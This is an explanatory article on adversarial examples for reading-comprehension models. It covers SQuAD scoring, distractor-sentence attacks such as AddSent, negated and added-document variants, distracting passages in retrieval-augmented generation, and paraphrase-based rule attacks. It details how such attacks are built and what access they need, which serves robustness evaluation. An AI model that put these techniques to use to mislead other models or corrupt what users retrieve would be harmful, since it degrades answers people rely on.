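# Generating adversarial examples for reading-comprehension models: methods, transfer between models, and cost

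## Reading-comprehension models and what counts as an adversarial example

A reading-comprehension model takes a passage and a question about it and returns an answer that should be in the passage. An adversarial example is a passage or question altered so that the model answers wrongly while a human reader still answers correctly. Researchers build such examples mainly as a check on test scores. A model can do well on an ordinary test by using patterns that happen to work for most questions, and its average score doesn't show whether it did this or understood the passages. For instance, it may find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take a name or a date from it.

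### SQuAD and its two scores

Much of the work on the subject grew out of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the most prominent pages of English Wikipedia, cut them into 23,215 paragraphs, and paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. The interface disabled copying and pasting, and reminded workers to use their own words. This produced 107,785 questions, each with an answer span, a continuous stretch of the passage. For example, the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is paired with a passage containing the statement that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer span is "gravity". The model has to choose among all the spans in the passage, without a list of options.

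The models of SQuAD's first years were built around this format. BiDAF, a 2016 neural network that many of the attacks target, estimates for each position in the passage the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there, then returns the most likely span. Later models based on BERT and RoBERTa do the same with a network pretrained on large amounts of text, so like BiDAF they can only return words from the passage.

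Current language models instead generate their answers piece by piece. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) notes that these models lack an explicit mechanism for referring to a particular part of their input. A user can ask for a word-for-word quotation, and *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compares language models under such instructions with purpose-built extractors. But nothing in the architecture forces the answer to be a span, and this affects scoring.

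Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Exact match gives 1 if the prediction is the same string as a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before comparing, the scoring code that Hugging Face hosts puts both strings in lower case and strips out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model returns "quarterback John Elway". Exact match is 0. For F1, two of the three predicted words are correct, so precision is 2/3, and the prediction contains both words of the correct answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

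$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

When a question has several reference answers, the prediction's score is its highest F1 against any of them. The model's overall score is the average over all questions.

F1 ignores word order and how much each word matters. In an example from a Stanford course handout, the prediction "Einstein" gets an F1 of about 0.67 against the reference "Albert Einstein". Predicting "19 October 1513" when the reference is "19 October 1512" would also get 0.67, even though the date is wrong. A middling F1 on a single question therefore doesn't show whether the model erred. Humans lose points too. On SQuAD's test set, they reached 86.8% F1 but only 77.0% exact match, mostly because one person included an inessential phrase that another left out.

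The problem is worse for language models. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people mark 1,288 answers from eight language models as correct or incorrect. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while the best of three language models acting as judge reached 0.85. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, found something similar on SQuAD 2.0, a successor to SQuAD that adds over 50,000 questions the passage does not answer. Claude Opus 4.6, with no training on the task, scored 85.21% by exact match and 92.81 out of 100 when a second language model gave graded credit for answers that meant the same as a reference. A smaller open model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 94.24% exact match after training on the task, probably in part because it learned the expected format. So if an attack lowers a language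 model's exact match or F1, part of the drop may come from a change in how the model words its answers.

### Adversarial accuracy

The standard framework comes from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Write *f* for the model, *p* for the passage, *q* for the question, *a* for the correct answer, and *v* for the F1 score that the model gets on an example. Standard accuracy over a test set *D* is the plain average:

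$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a),\, f\big)$$

An adversary *A* is a procedure that takes an example (*p*, *q*, *a*), and optionally the model, and returns an altered example (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). Adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on what the adversary returns:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

If a model gets F1 scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 on a test set of three questions, its standard accuracy is 0.6. If the adversary finds an alteration that lowers the first score to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, adversarial accuracy is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. Adversarial accuracy still includes questions the model had already got wrong, so the gap between the two accuracies is the informative quantity.

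Adversarial accuracy depends on both the model and the adversary. A high value can mean that the model is robust or that the adversary was weak. For example, AddSent, Jia and Liang's method of adding a distractor sentence built by rules, returns the original example when it finds no usable sentence, so the model's score on that example doesn't change. If the altered examples are fair, adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible adversary.

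Jia and Liang define "fair" by two requirements. The altered example must be valid, meaning that a human would judge *a′* to be the correct answer to *q′* given *p′*. It must also be close to the original in some sense. Their adversaries keep it close, without a defined distance measure, by adding one sentence to the end of the passage and changing nothing else in the passage, question or answer. The altered example is then valid as long as the new sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer.

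Altered examples have to be checked for validity, usually by inspecting them or by having people answer them. Jia and Liang read 100 cases in which a distractor had fooled a version of BiDAF and found one that was arguably invalid, because the procedure had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and the distractor still answered the question. Having people answer the examples is a noisier check, because people also make mistakes on unaltered examples (Jia and Liang's crowdworkers scored 92.6 F1 on those), so an error on an altered passage may not come from the alteration.

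Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, object that attacks which add or paraphrase whole sentences cannot guarantee validity. This seems right, but a careful study can estimate the share of invalid examples. The 1 in 100 above is a low share, though it comes from a method in which crowdworkers had already filtered the sentences.

### Why text differs from images

The idea of an adversarial example came to text from image classification, where an attacker changes the label a classifier gives a picture by adding noise too faint for a person to see. The noise cannot change what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same and there is no need to check separately that the example is valid.

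Text has no equivalent of the faint noise that can be added to an image, because pixel values vary continuously while a word can only be kept or replaced, and a reader can see every replacement. Even a small edit can also change the meaning. Replacing one word in "Tesla moved to Prague in 1880" can make the sentence false or make it about somebody else. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the same two difficulties in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that text is discrete and that an attack has to respect its meaning. An attack on text can keep the correct answer fixed, and there are two quite different ways of doing so.

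An attacker can reword the input without changing its meaning, which is the nearest analogue of adding noise to an image. If the model then changes its answer, it is oversensitive. For example, an oversensitive model might answer "gravity" to "What causes precipitation to fall?" but "condensation" to "What makes precipitation fall?". Jia and Liang did not use this method because reliable automatic paraphrasing was hard to find in 2017 and most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

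Jia and Liang added text that resembles the question but is about something else. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose correct answer is "Prague", the added sentence could be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." This sentence has no bearing on the question because the person and year are different. A model that now answers "Chicago" is overstable, meaning that it treats the sentence as answering the question although the meaning differs. In Jia and Liang's opening example, the passage says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A version of BiDAF answers correctly at first, but it answers "Jeff Dean" after the addition of a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

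Oversensitivity and overstability are nearly opposites: an oversensitive model reacts to differences that do not matter, while an overstable one misses differences that do. A single model can have both faults, and passing a test for one is no evidence about the other. Rajpurkar and colleagues' baseline, a simple statistical model, gave an early hint of why overstability might be common on SQuAD. It reached only 51.0% F1 but picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Usually only one sentence in an ordinary passage closely resembles the question, so a model can find it with little more than matching words and grammatical patterns, but a distractor adds a second sentence that also resembles the question. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness (2026)* still starts from this weakness, in transformer models (the family that includes BERT) that score near human level on SQuAD.

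### What the adversary can see

Adversaries also differ in how much of the model they can observe. The table combines Zang and colleagues' four levels with NIST's broader classes.

| What the adversary sees | Zang and colleagues | NIST | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | blind | black-box | Altering text on a general theory of what confuses models |
| Final answers | decision-based | black-box | Trying alterations and keeping one that produces a wrong answer |
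| Probabilities of answers | score-based | black-box | Telling whether an alteration that has not yet worked is getting closer |
| Parameters and gradients | gradient-based | white-box | Calculating which changes to the input should increase the error most |

(A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes with each number in its input. NIST also has a gray-box class for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.)

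A black-box adversary may see a model's probabilities or only its final answers, and this difference affects which searches are possible. Suppose an added word lowers the model's probability for the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6. An adversary that sees only final answers observes no change and has no reason to keep the word, while one that sees probabilities can keep it and look for the next. For this reason, AddAny, Jia and Liang's search for distracting word sequences that need not make sense, requires probabilities. They did not run it on the twelve further models they tested because not all of those models exposed probabilities.

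Zang and colleagues classify Jia and Liang's sentence-adding attack as "blind", but this fits only the variant that adds a random human-approved sentence. The full AddSent runs the model on every approved sentence for a question and keeps the one that gives the worst answer, so it needs access to the model's final answers. Checking what access each method needs is safer than relying on its label.

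### Aims, scope and method

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. For classifiers, the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes an untargeted attack as lowering the model's confidence in the correct output and a targeted attack as raising its confidence in the chosen one. Span models can return only words from the passage, so an attacker who wants a particular answer has to make sure the passage contains it. AddSent adds a specific false answer to the passage, but it is still untargeted because Jia and Liang score only how far the model's answer is from the correct one.

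Most attacks produce a separate alteration for each question, but a universal attack uses the same one for every input. In reading comprehension, this alteration is a universal trigger, a fixed word sequence meant to produce a chosen answer when added to any passage. Once the attacker has found the trigger, they can add it to new passages without access to the model.

Methods for producing the altered text are mainly either hand-designed or search-based. In a hand-designed method, a person works out what will confuse the model, then either writes rules that a program applies to thousands of examples or writes each question individually. In a search-based method, a program tries many alterations and uses the model's outputs or gradients to choose which to keep. The two types overlap a good deal. *TextAttack* (2020), a software package for attacks on language models, divides an attack into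 a goal, constraints, a way of transforming text and a search method, and classifies 16 published attacks by these components. In such an attack, a person may have written the constraints and the list of permitted replacements, while a program does the searching. AddSent also combines the two types. Rules draft the sentence, crowdworkers repair and filter it, and a very small search picks the most damaging version that remains.

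When an attack consults a model to build an adversarial example, that model is called the source model. The victim model is the one on which the example is tested, and it may be the same model. Transfer is the degree to which examples built against a source model also fool a different victim model. An attacker who cannot see inside the victim can build examples against a substitute they control and then try them on the victim. Transfer also helps evaluators interpret failures, since an example that fools only its source model may reflect a quirk of that model, while one that fools many models is more likely to expose a weakness they share.

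## Distractor sentences built by hand-written rules

A program can use hand-written rules to draft distractors for thousands of questions, so no one has to think up each one. AddSent, the method behind the Jeff Dean example, turns each question into a statement about something else.

### AddSent step by step

Jia and Liang illustrate the method with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

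The first step alters the question so that the finished sentence cannot answer the original question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe that is usually the same part of speech, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". GloVe represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. The question is now "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds no word to change, AddSent returns the original example.

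A word's near neighbour in GloVe can name a different thing of the same kind, like another television network, but it can also be a near-synonym. This is probably how "Muslim" became "Islamic" in the one arguably invalid example that Jia and Liang found.

The second step picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from the labels that language-processing software gives to names and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer by hand for each type. For instance, the fake answer for a person is always "Jeff Dean". In the ABC example, the software had labelled the correct answer only as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

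The third step combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules that work on the question's grammatical structure. The altered question consists of "What", a noun phrase ("NBC division") and a verb phrase ("handles foreign television distribution"). The rule for this pattern replaces "What" with "The" and inserts "of" and the fake answer between the two phrases, which gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

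This sentence is strange but grammatical. Many others are ungrammatical because the rules don't cover every form of question and the software sometimes makes parsing errors. So in the fourth step, five crowdworkers independently edit each sentence, producing up to five versions. Three more crowdworkers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The approved sentence goes at the end of the passage. Jia and Liang call this choice somewhat arbitrary, but they avoided the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and the middle because a sentence added there might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

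### Worst of five, or one at random

When several versions pass the filtering, AddSent queries the model a few times per question and keeps the version that makes it answer worst. AddOneSent, a variant, picks one of the approved versions at random without querying any model, so every model gets the same sentence. Comparing the two shows how much of the drop in performance comes from the sentences themselves and how much from choosing among them.

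Jia and Liang tested both on 1,000 questions sampled at random from SQuAD's development set. They had developed the method on single and ensemble versions of two models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, another span model of 2016. (An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks.) These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
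| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |

They then ran the two methods on twelve published models that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, the mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. Under AddOneSent, which adds a random approved sentence, the mean was 46.6. The rules and the editing therefore account for about three quarters of the loss, and consulting the model accounts for the rest.

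No model did well under AddSent. Two versions of the Mnemonic Reader model scored highest, at 46.2 and 46.6, although three other models scored higher than both on the original passages. Jia and Liang suggest that a component linking distant parts of the passage helps Mnemonic Reader gather all the evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this explanation.

### How people do on the same passages

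The models' lower scores would be weak evidence about how models read if the added sentences also misled people. Jia and Liang showed each question and passage to three crowdworkers, who copied their answer from the passage. They took the majority answer, or a random one of the three if all differed. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

The 13.1-point drop under AddSent exaggerates how much the sentences mislead people. AddSent counts the worst result among up to five versions of a passage, each given to a different group of workers. People make occasional mistakes on any passage, and five groups have five chances to make one that counts. If the majority answer is wrong 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the distractor, and the groups err independently, the chance that at least one of five groups is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

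AddOneSent tests each question with only one distractor, so its figure is fairer. On that measure, people lost 3.4 points, while the four models in the table lost between 30 and 34. When people answered a question correctly before the alteration but wrongly after it, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang read 100 BiDAF failures and, apart from the "Islamic" case, found seven minor grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", and none that seriously hindered understanding. Checking failures is a fairly demanding test, since a distractor that really did answer the question would probably change the model's answer. Still, with one invalid case in a sample of 100, the true share of invalid cases could be as high as about 5%.

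In the same kind of sample, 75 sentences changed a name, 33 used an antonym and 17 changed a number or date, and some did more than one of these. Seven contained other changes that crowdworkers made while editing. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". The added sentence is about the wrong country and describes no method of curbing corruption, so very little besides the shared words could explain the model's answer.

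### Varying the position and the fake answer

AddSent always puts its distractor last and takes the fake answer from a short fixed list. These patterns don't matter when the model has never seen such examples, but a model trained on them can learn to ignore the last sentence and reject fake answers such as "Jeff Dean", regardless of meaning. Jia and Liang suspected that their retrained model had done this.

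Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both regularities. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random position in the passage. If distractors always come last, the last sentence never contains the correct answer. With random insertion, answer sentences are distributed across positions almost as they are in ordinary SQuAD passages, so a model can no longer use position to identify the distractor.

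AddSentDiverse also sorts all the answers in SQuAD's training data by type. For each question, it randomly picks a different answer of the same type as the correct one. For a question about a place, AddSent always uses "Chicago", but AddSentDiverse might use any other place that appears as an answer in the training data. This produces far too many fake answers for a model to memorise as a list of words to avoid.

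Wang and Bansal also tested whether these details matter for a model trained only on ordinary SQuAD data. They used an extended version of BiDAF that ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. For each question, they recorded the model's worst result among several distractors, as in AddSent.

| Distractor | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 84.65 |
| At the end (AddSent) | 42.45 |
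| At the beginning | 41.46 |
| At a random position | 40.48 |
| At the beginning, with different fake answers | 41.96 |

The four attacked scores are within two points of each other, so AddSent's success does not depend on placing the distractor sentence last or on its particular fake answers, at least for this model. Varying the placement and fake answers matters mainly for retraining, where it prevents a model from learning to recognise the method instead of learning to read more carefully.

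Random placement sometimes puts the distractor in the middle of the passage, which Jia and Liang avoided because it may confuse what later pronouns refer to. Wang and Bansal's scores don't measure this possible problem. It matters less for training data than for a test, where each altered example has to stay valid. Wang and Bansal also found that some of their improved model's remaining errors on AddSent came from malformed distractors that did answer the question, so AddSent includes a few invalid examples even after filtering.

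### Negated sentences

The models above always return a span, but a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can also predict that the passage doesn't contain an answer. A distractor can therefore cause a different error, in which the model predicts "no answer" for a question it could have answered.

In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) attacked BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a variant of BERT designed to predict spans) with sentences similar to AddOneSent's. When trained on the original SQuAD, the three models scored 88.4 to 91.5 F1 without these sentences and lost 21 to 25 points with them. Pretraining had raised their scores on unmodified passages well above BiDAF's but had not removed the weakness to distractors. When the same models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, the distractor made them switch from a correct answer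 to "unanswerable" on 15% to 21% of the questions.

Tran and colleagues suspected that these models look for the sentence most similar to the question and judge from that sentence alone whether the question has an answer. To test this, they built distractors that overlap heavily with the question but plainly contradict it. The rule turns the question into a statement with a fake answer and inserts "not" before an adjective. For example, one question asks what choice is typically left independent to keep a discussion abstract, and the correct answer is "encoding". The added sentence ends with "base64 choice is typically left not independent". A careful reader should ignore it and rely on the sentence about encoding.

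Negated distractor sentences lowered F1 much more than AddOneSent-style ones. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) report average scores for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 2.0. On answerable questions, average F1 fell from 83.3 to 55.4 with AddOneSent-style sentences and to 29.7 with negated ones.

These numbers are not direct AddOneSent scores, because Tran and Kretchmar use the word closest to the correct answer in GloVe as the fake answer, whereas Jia and Liang used their list of 26. Tran and Kretchmar's sentences can also be clumsy, as in a body of water "found to the not east". More importantly, much of the drop comes from refusals. When negated sentences were added in the 2023 experiment, the models' answers changed from correct to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of all questions, depending on the model, and from correct to wrong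 on another 18% to 23%. F1 gives both kinds of error little or no credit, although a user might well prefer a refusal to a false answer.

### Added documents for questions that need two texts

HotpotQA is a dataset of 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one text. For each question, the model receives ten Wikipedia documents, of which two contain the necessary facts and eight are meant to distract it. One question in effect asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. One relevant document identifies his employer as Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives the company's headquarters as Mumbai.

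Answering the question should require both documents, but none of the other eight mentions a headquarters. A model can therefore find "Mumbai" by searching for the word "headquarters", without identifying Warrier's employer. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions that link two documents through a shared name.

Their method, AddDoc, blocks the shortcut by adding whole documents:

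1. It copies the document that contains the answer and changes the answer to a similar word from GloVe, so "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". If it finds no suitable word, it takes an answer from another question.
2. The copy now contradicts the original, because both describe Tata Consultancy Services. AddDoc therefore replaces the company's name in the copy with a random document title, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit".
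3. A name that appears nowhere else could give the fake document away, so AddDoc also includes another document that mentions the new name.

Each new document replaces one of the eight distracting ones, so the total stays at ten. The documents now give headquarters for two companies, and only the document about Warrier shows which company is relevant.

Jiang and Bansal measured exact match because a fake answer often shares words with the correct one and would earn partial credit under F1. With four fake documents added for each document containing the answer, the exact match of a strong model of the time fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. AddDoc does not alter examples with comparison questions, such as whether two people are the same age, which make up about 21% of the development set. If scores on these stayed the same, scores on the remaining questions fell by about 20 points. The researchers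 checked 50 altered examples and found none that contradicted the correct answer.

AddDoc cannot help when one document contains everything the question asks for. In one example, a document names both the director and the producers of the film in the question, and any fake document similar enough to mislead the model would also contradict the answer.

Large language models showed a similar weakness a few years later. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested open and commercial models on multi-hop questions with added paragraphs that seemed to support another answer. GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points when the prompt contained four such paragraphs, even though GPT-4 had helped generate the test.

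### Distractors and current language models

A search found no published AddSent scores for current large language models, though some may exist. Researchers still use the method. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* includes AddSent in its tests, along with hedged and negated variants such as "Contrary to popular belief, 1887 is not the correct answer." However, its example of an AddSent distractor would fail Jia and Liang's validity requirement because it contradicts the correct answer. The passage dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889, and the added sentence says Gustave Eiffel built the same tower in 1887. A proper AddSent sentence would be about a different structure.

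The closest recent evidence concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to a language model's prompt along with the question. The search often returns passages that are related to the question but don't answer it, and these work much like distractors even when nobody planted them.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such passages are. They gave a model a question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, with instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

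$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.1, the passage's distracting effect is 0.9. Computing this requires access to the model's output probabilities.

The researchers then put an irrelevant passage next to one that contained the correct answer. They compared "weak" distractors, with an effect below 0.2, and "hard" ones, with an effect above 0.8, on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from search logs. They tried both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the correct passage alone, and the number of points each model lost when a distractor joined it:

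| Model | Correct passage only (%) | Loss with weak distractor | Loss with hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

(The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

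Hard distractors lowered every model's score by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The three smallest models each lost more than 11 points and the largest lost the least, which suggests that larger models resist distractors better, though one 70-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a trend. All seven are open models well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so it is uncertain how much hard distractors would affect those systems.

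The losses are much smaller than AddSent's, but the results are only loosely comparable. Amiraz and colleagues used different questions and whole passages, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. They also chose hard distractors by how the model responded to the distractor alone, whereas AddSent searches for the sentence that most harms performance when the correct evidence is also present.

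One study took some of its distractor passages from ordinary retrieval. For the rest, the researchers designed four categories by hand and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the passages from a few examples. The first category covers a related topic without giving an answer, and the second describes a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different. The third denies a wrong answer, and the fourth presents a wrong answer as uncertain. On average, passages presenting a wrong answer as uncertain were the most distracting, and passages on a related topic were the least.

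In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the reference answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated passage calls it a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though its prompt also contained the correct passage. The distracting effect of the generated passage was 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B but 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

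The same question shows a weakness in the validity check. An automatic filter removed passages that contained or implied the reference answer, but it did not look for other defensible answers. A well-known song can feature in several films, so a retrieved passage that correctly named a different film would pass the filter. A model that answered with that film would lose credit without having misread anything. Some of the seven models' losses may therefore come from reasonable answers, but the published scores do not show how many.

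Better retrieval doesn't solve the problem of distracting passages and can make it worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by relevance, raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages that remained near the top. A passage that resembles an answer closely enough for the search and the reranker to rank it highly is also likely to mislead the model that reads it. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) likewise reports that models answer wrongly when the prompt contains distracting passages, even if a reranker has put highly relevant passages first.

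In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) worked mostly with 8-billion-parameter models and constructed three types of misleading document. A "conflicting" document replaces the correct answer with a false one, such as "Taipei 101" in place of "Burj Khalifa" as the world's tallest building. This contradicts the correct answer, so it would not be a valid adversarial example under Jia and Liang's definition. An "adversarial" document changes both the answer and the subject, and automatic checks ensure that it neither contains nor contradicts the correct answer, so it is the closest of the three to an AddSent sentence.

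A "negated" document puts the correct answer in a negative statement, for example that Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building. A model that ignored the "not" and copied the name would still get the question right. Tran and Kretchmar's negated sentences contain a fake answer instead, so a model that copies from them gets the question wrong.

To check that such documents could plausibly reach a model, Won and colleagues added them to the 20 documents returned by a search and had a reranker sort them all. On a set of medical questions, negated and conflicting documents ranked on average within about the top tenth of the list. Adversarial documents sometimes ranked much lower, which the researchers attribute to their changed names. A reranker may therefore keep many documents that contradict the correct answer but filter out some of those most like AddSent's distractors.

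## Rewording questions and passages by rule, and edits that occur naturally

An attacker can also change the original text rather than add a distractor next to it. If the change keeps the meaning, it tests for oversensitivity, which Jia and Liang (2017) had left aside. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used machine translation to produce usable paraphrases of single sentences.

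### Rewrite rules from back-translation

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for general rules, such as "replace 'What is' with 'What's'", that make a model err on many questions. Their method first finds individual paraphrases that change the model's answer, then generalises them into rules.

The paraphrases come from back-translation. A program translates a question into Portuguese and French and then back into English, which produces many candidate wordings with a probability for each. These probabilities are not comparable between questions, because a question with many good paraphrases splits its probability among them. The method therefore divides the probability of a paraphrase *x′* by the probability of getting the original question *x* back unchanged:

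$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if *S* is at least 0.0008, a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set from crowdworkers' judgements. The program runs the model on the paraphrases and keeps those that change its answer. It needs only the model's final answers.

Suppose "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" get different answers. The smallest edit that turns one into the other is What→Which. The program also generates versions that include neighbouring words (What color→Which color) or replace words with their part of speech (What NOUN→Which NOUN). It then discards any rule for which fewer than 90% of the resulting questions count as equivalent to the originals. What NOUN→Which NOUN passes this test, but What→Which fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"

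Many of the surviving rules overlap, and a person will look at only a limited number of them. The program therefore looks for the set of rules *R*, up to that limit, that maximises

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R} \; S(x, r(x)) \cdot \mathrm{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

where *r*(*x*) is the question after applying rule *r*, and SEA is 1 if the new question counts as equivalent and changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Each question counts once, under its best rule, so a rule that only repeats errors already covered adds nothing. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, but adding the most useful rule at each step guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. Finally, a person reads the selected rules and rejects those that change the meaning.

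These are some of the rules for BiDAF, with the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

| Rule | Reworded question | Answer before | Answer after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is→What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions | Teachers in Wales | 2% |
| What NOUN→Which NOUN | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal | wool | 1% |
| What VERB→So what VERB | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching | educational institutions | 2% |
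| ?→?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km | more than 1,050,000 | 3% |

The shares are small partly because they are percentages of all the answers BiDAF had got right, and most rules fit only some questions. A few of the new answers may also be acceptable. One contraction changed BiDAF's answer from "chum salmon" to "keta", another name for the same fish. But the extra question mark doesn't change the meaning of the question about the Rhine.

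Ribeiro and colleagues ran their user studies on questions about images and on film reviews, where people can judge a prediction at a glance, rather than on reading comprehension. They asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules and then vet the generated ones. The experts' own rules changed 3.0% of correct predictions on images and 3.3% on reviews. The generated rules they accepted changed 14.2% and 10.9%, which shows that even experts found it hard to guess which harmless rewordings would change a model's predictions.

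### Paraphrased questions

Ribeiro and colleagues searched for rewordings that a particular model got wrong, so their results don't show how often an ordinary rewording causes an error. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built a test set of reworded SQuAD questions without using any question-answering model.

Gan and Ng trained a neural network to reword a question so that it includes a suggested word or phrase, taken from PPDB, a large database of automatically collected paraphrases. A program looked up every sequence of up to six words in the question and passed each suggested replacement to the network. It kept a new question only if a separate model gave it a similarity score above 0.95. Two crowdworkers then rated each of 3,000 paraphrases, and Gan and Ng accepted those that both considered equivalent to the original.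 With at most one paraphrase per original, this left 1,062 questions.

They also wrote 56 questions by hand to mislead the model. For each, they found a wrong answer of the right type in the passage and reworded the original question using words near that answer. One passage says that *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for HDTV from 2009. The original question asks in what year the programme began being shown in HDTV. When the question is reworded as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model's answer changes from 2009 to 1963.

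Gan and Ng tested BERT, BiDAF and DrQA, another span model of the period. The table gives F1 on each set, with the score on the same questions in their original wording first:

| Model | 1,062 generated paraphrases | 56 hand-written paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 → 87.6 | 89.3 → 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 → 74.3 | 81.0 → 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 → 73.5 | 81.6 → 38.3 |

The generated paraphrases lowered each model's score by two to three points. The hand-written ones lowered it by 26 to 43, though there were only 56 questions, so each one counts for almost two points. The hand-written paraphrases also test something different, because they make a sentence already in the passage resemble the question more closely, and that sentence then works like one of AddSent's distractors. A model that answers 1963 is oversensitive, because it changed its answer although the question's meaning stayed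 the same. But it changed its answer because it accepted a sentence that isn't about HDTV, which is overstability.

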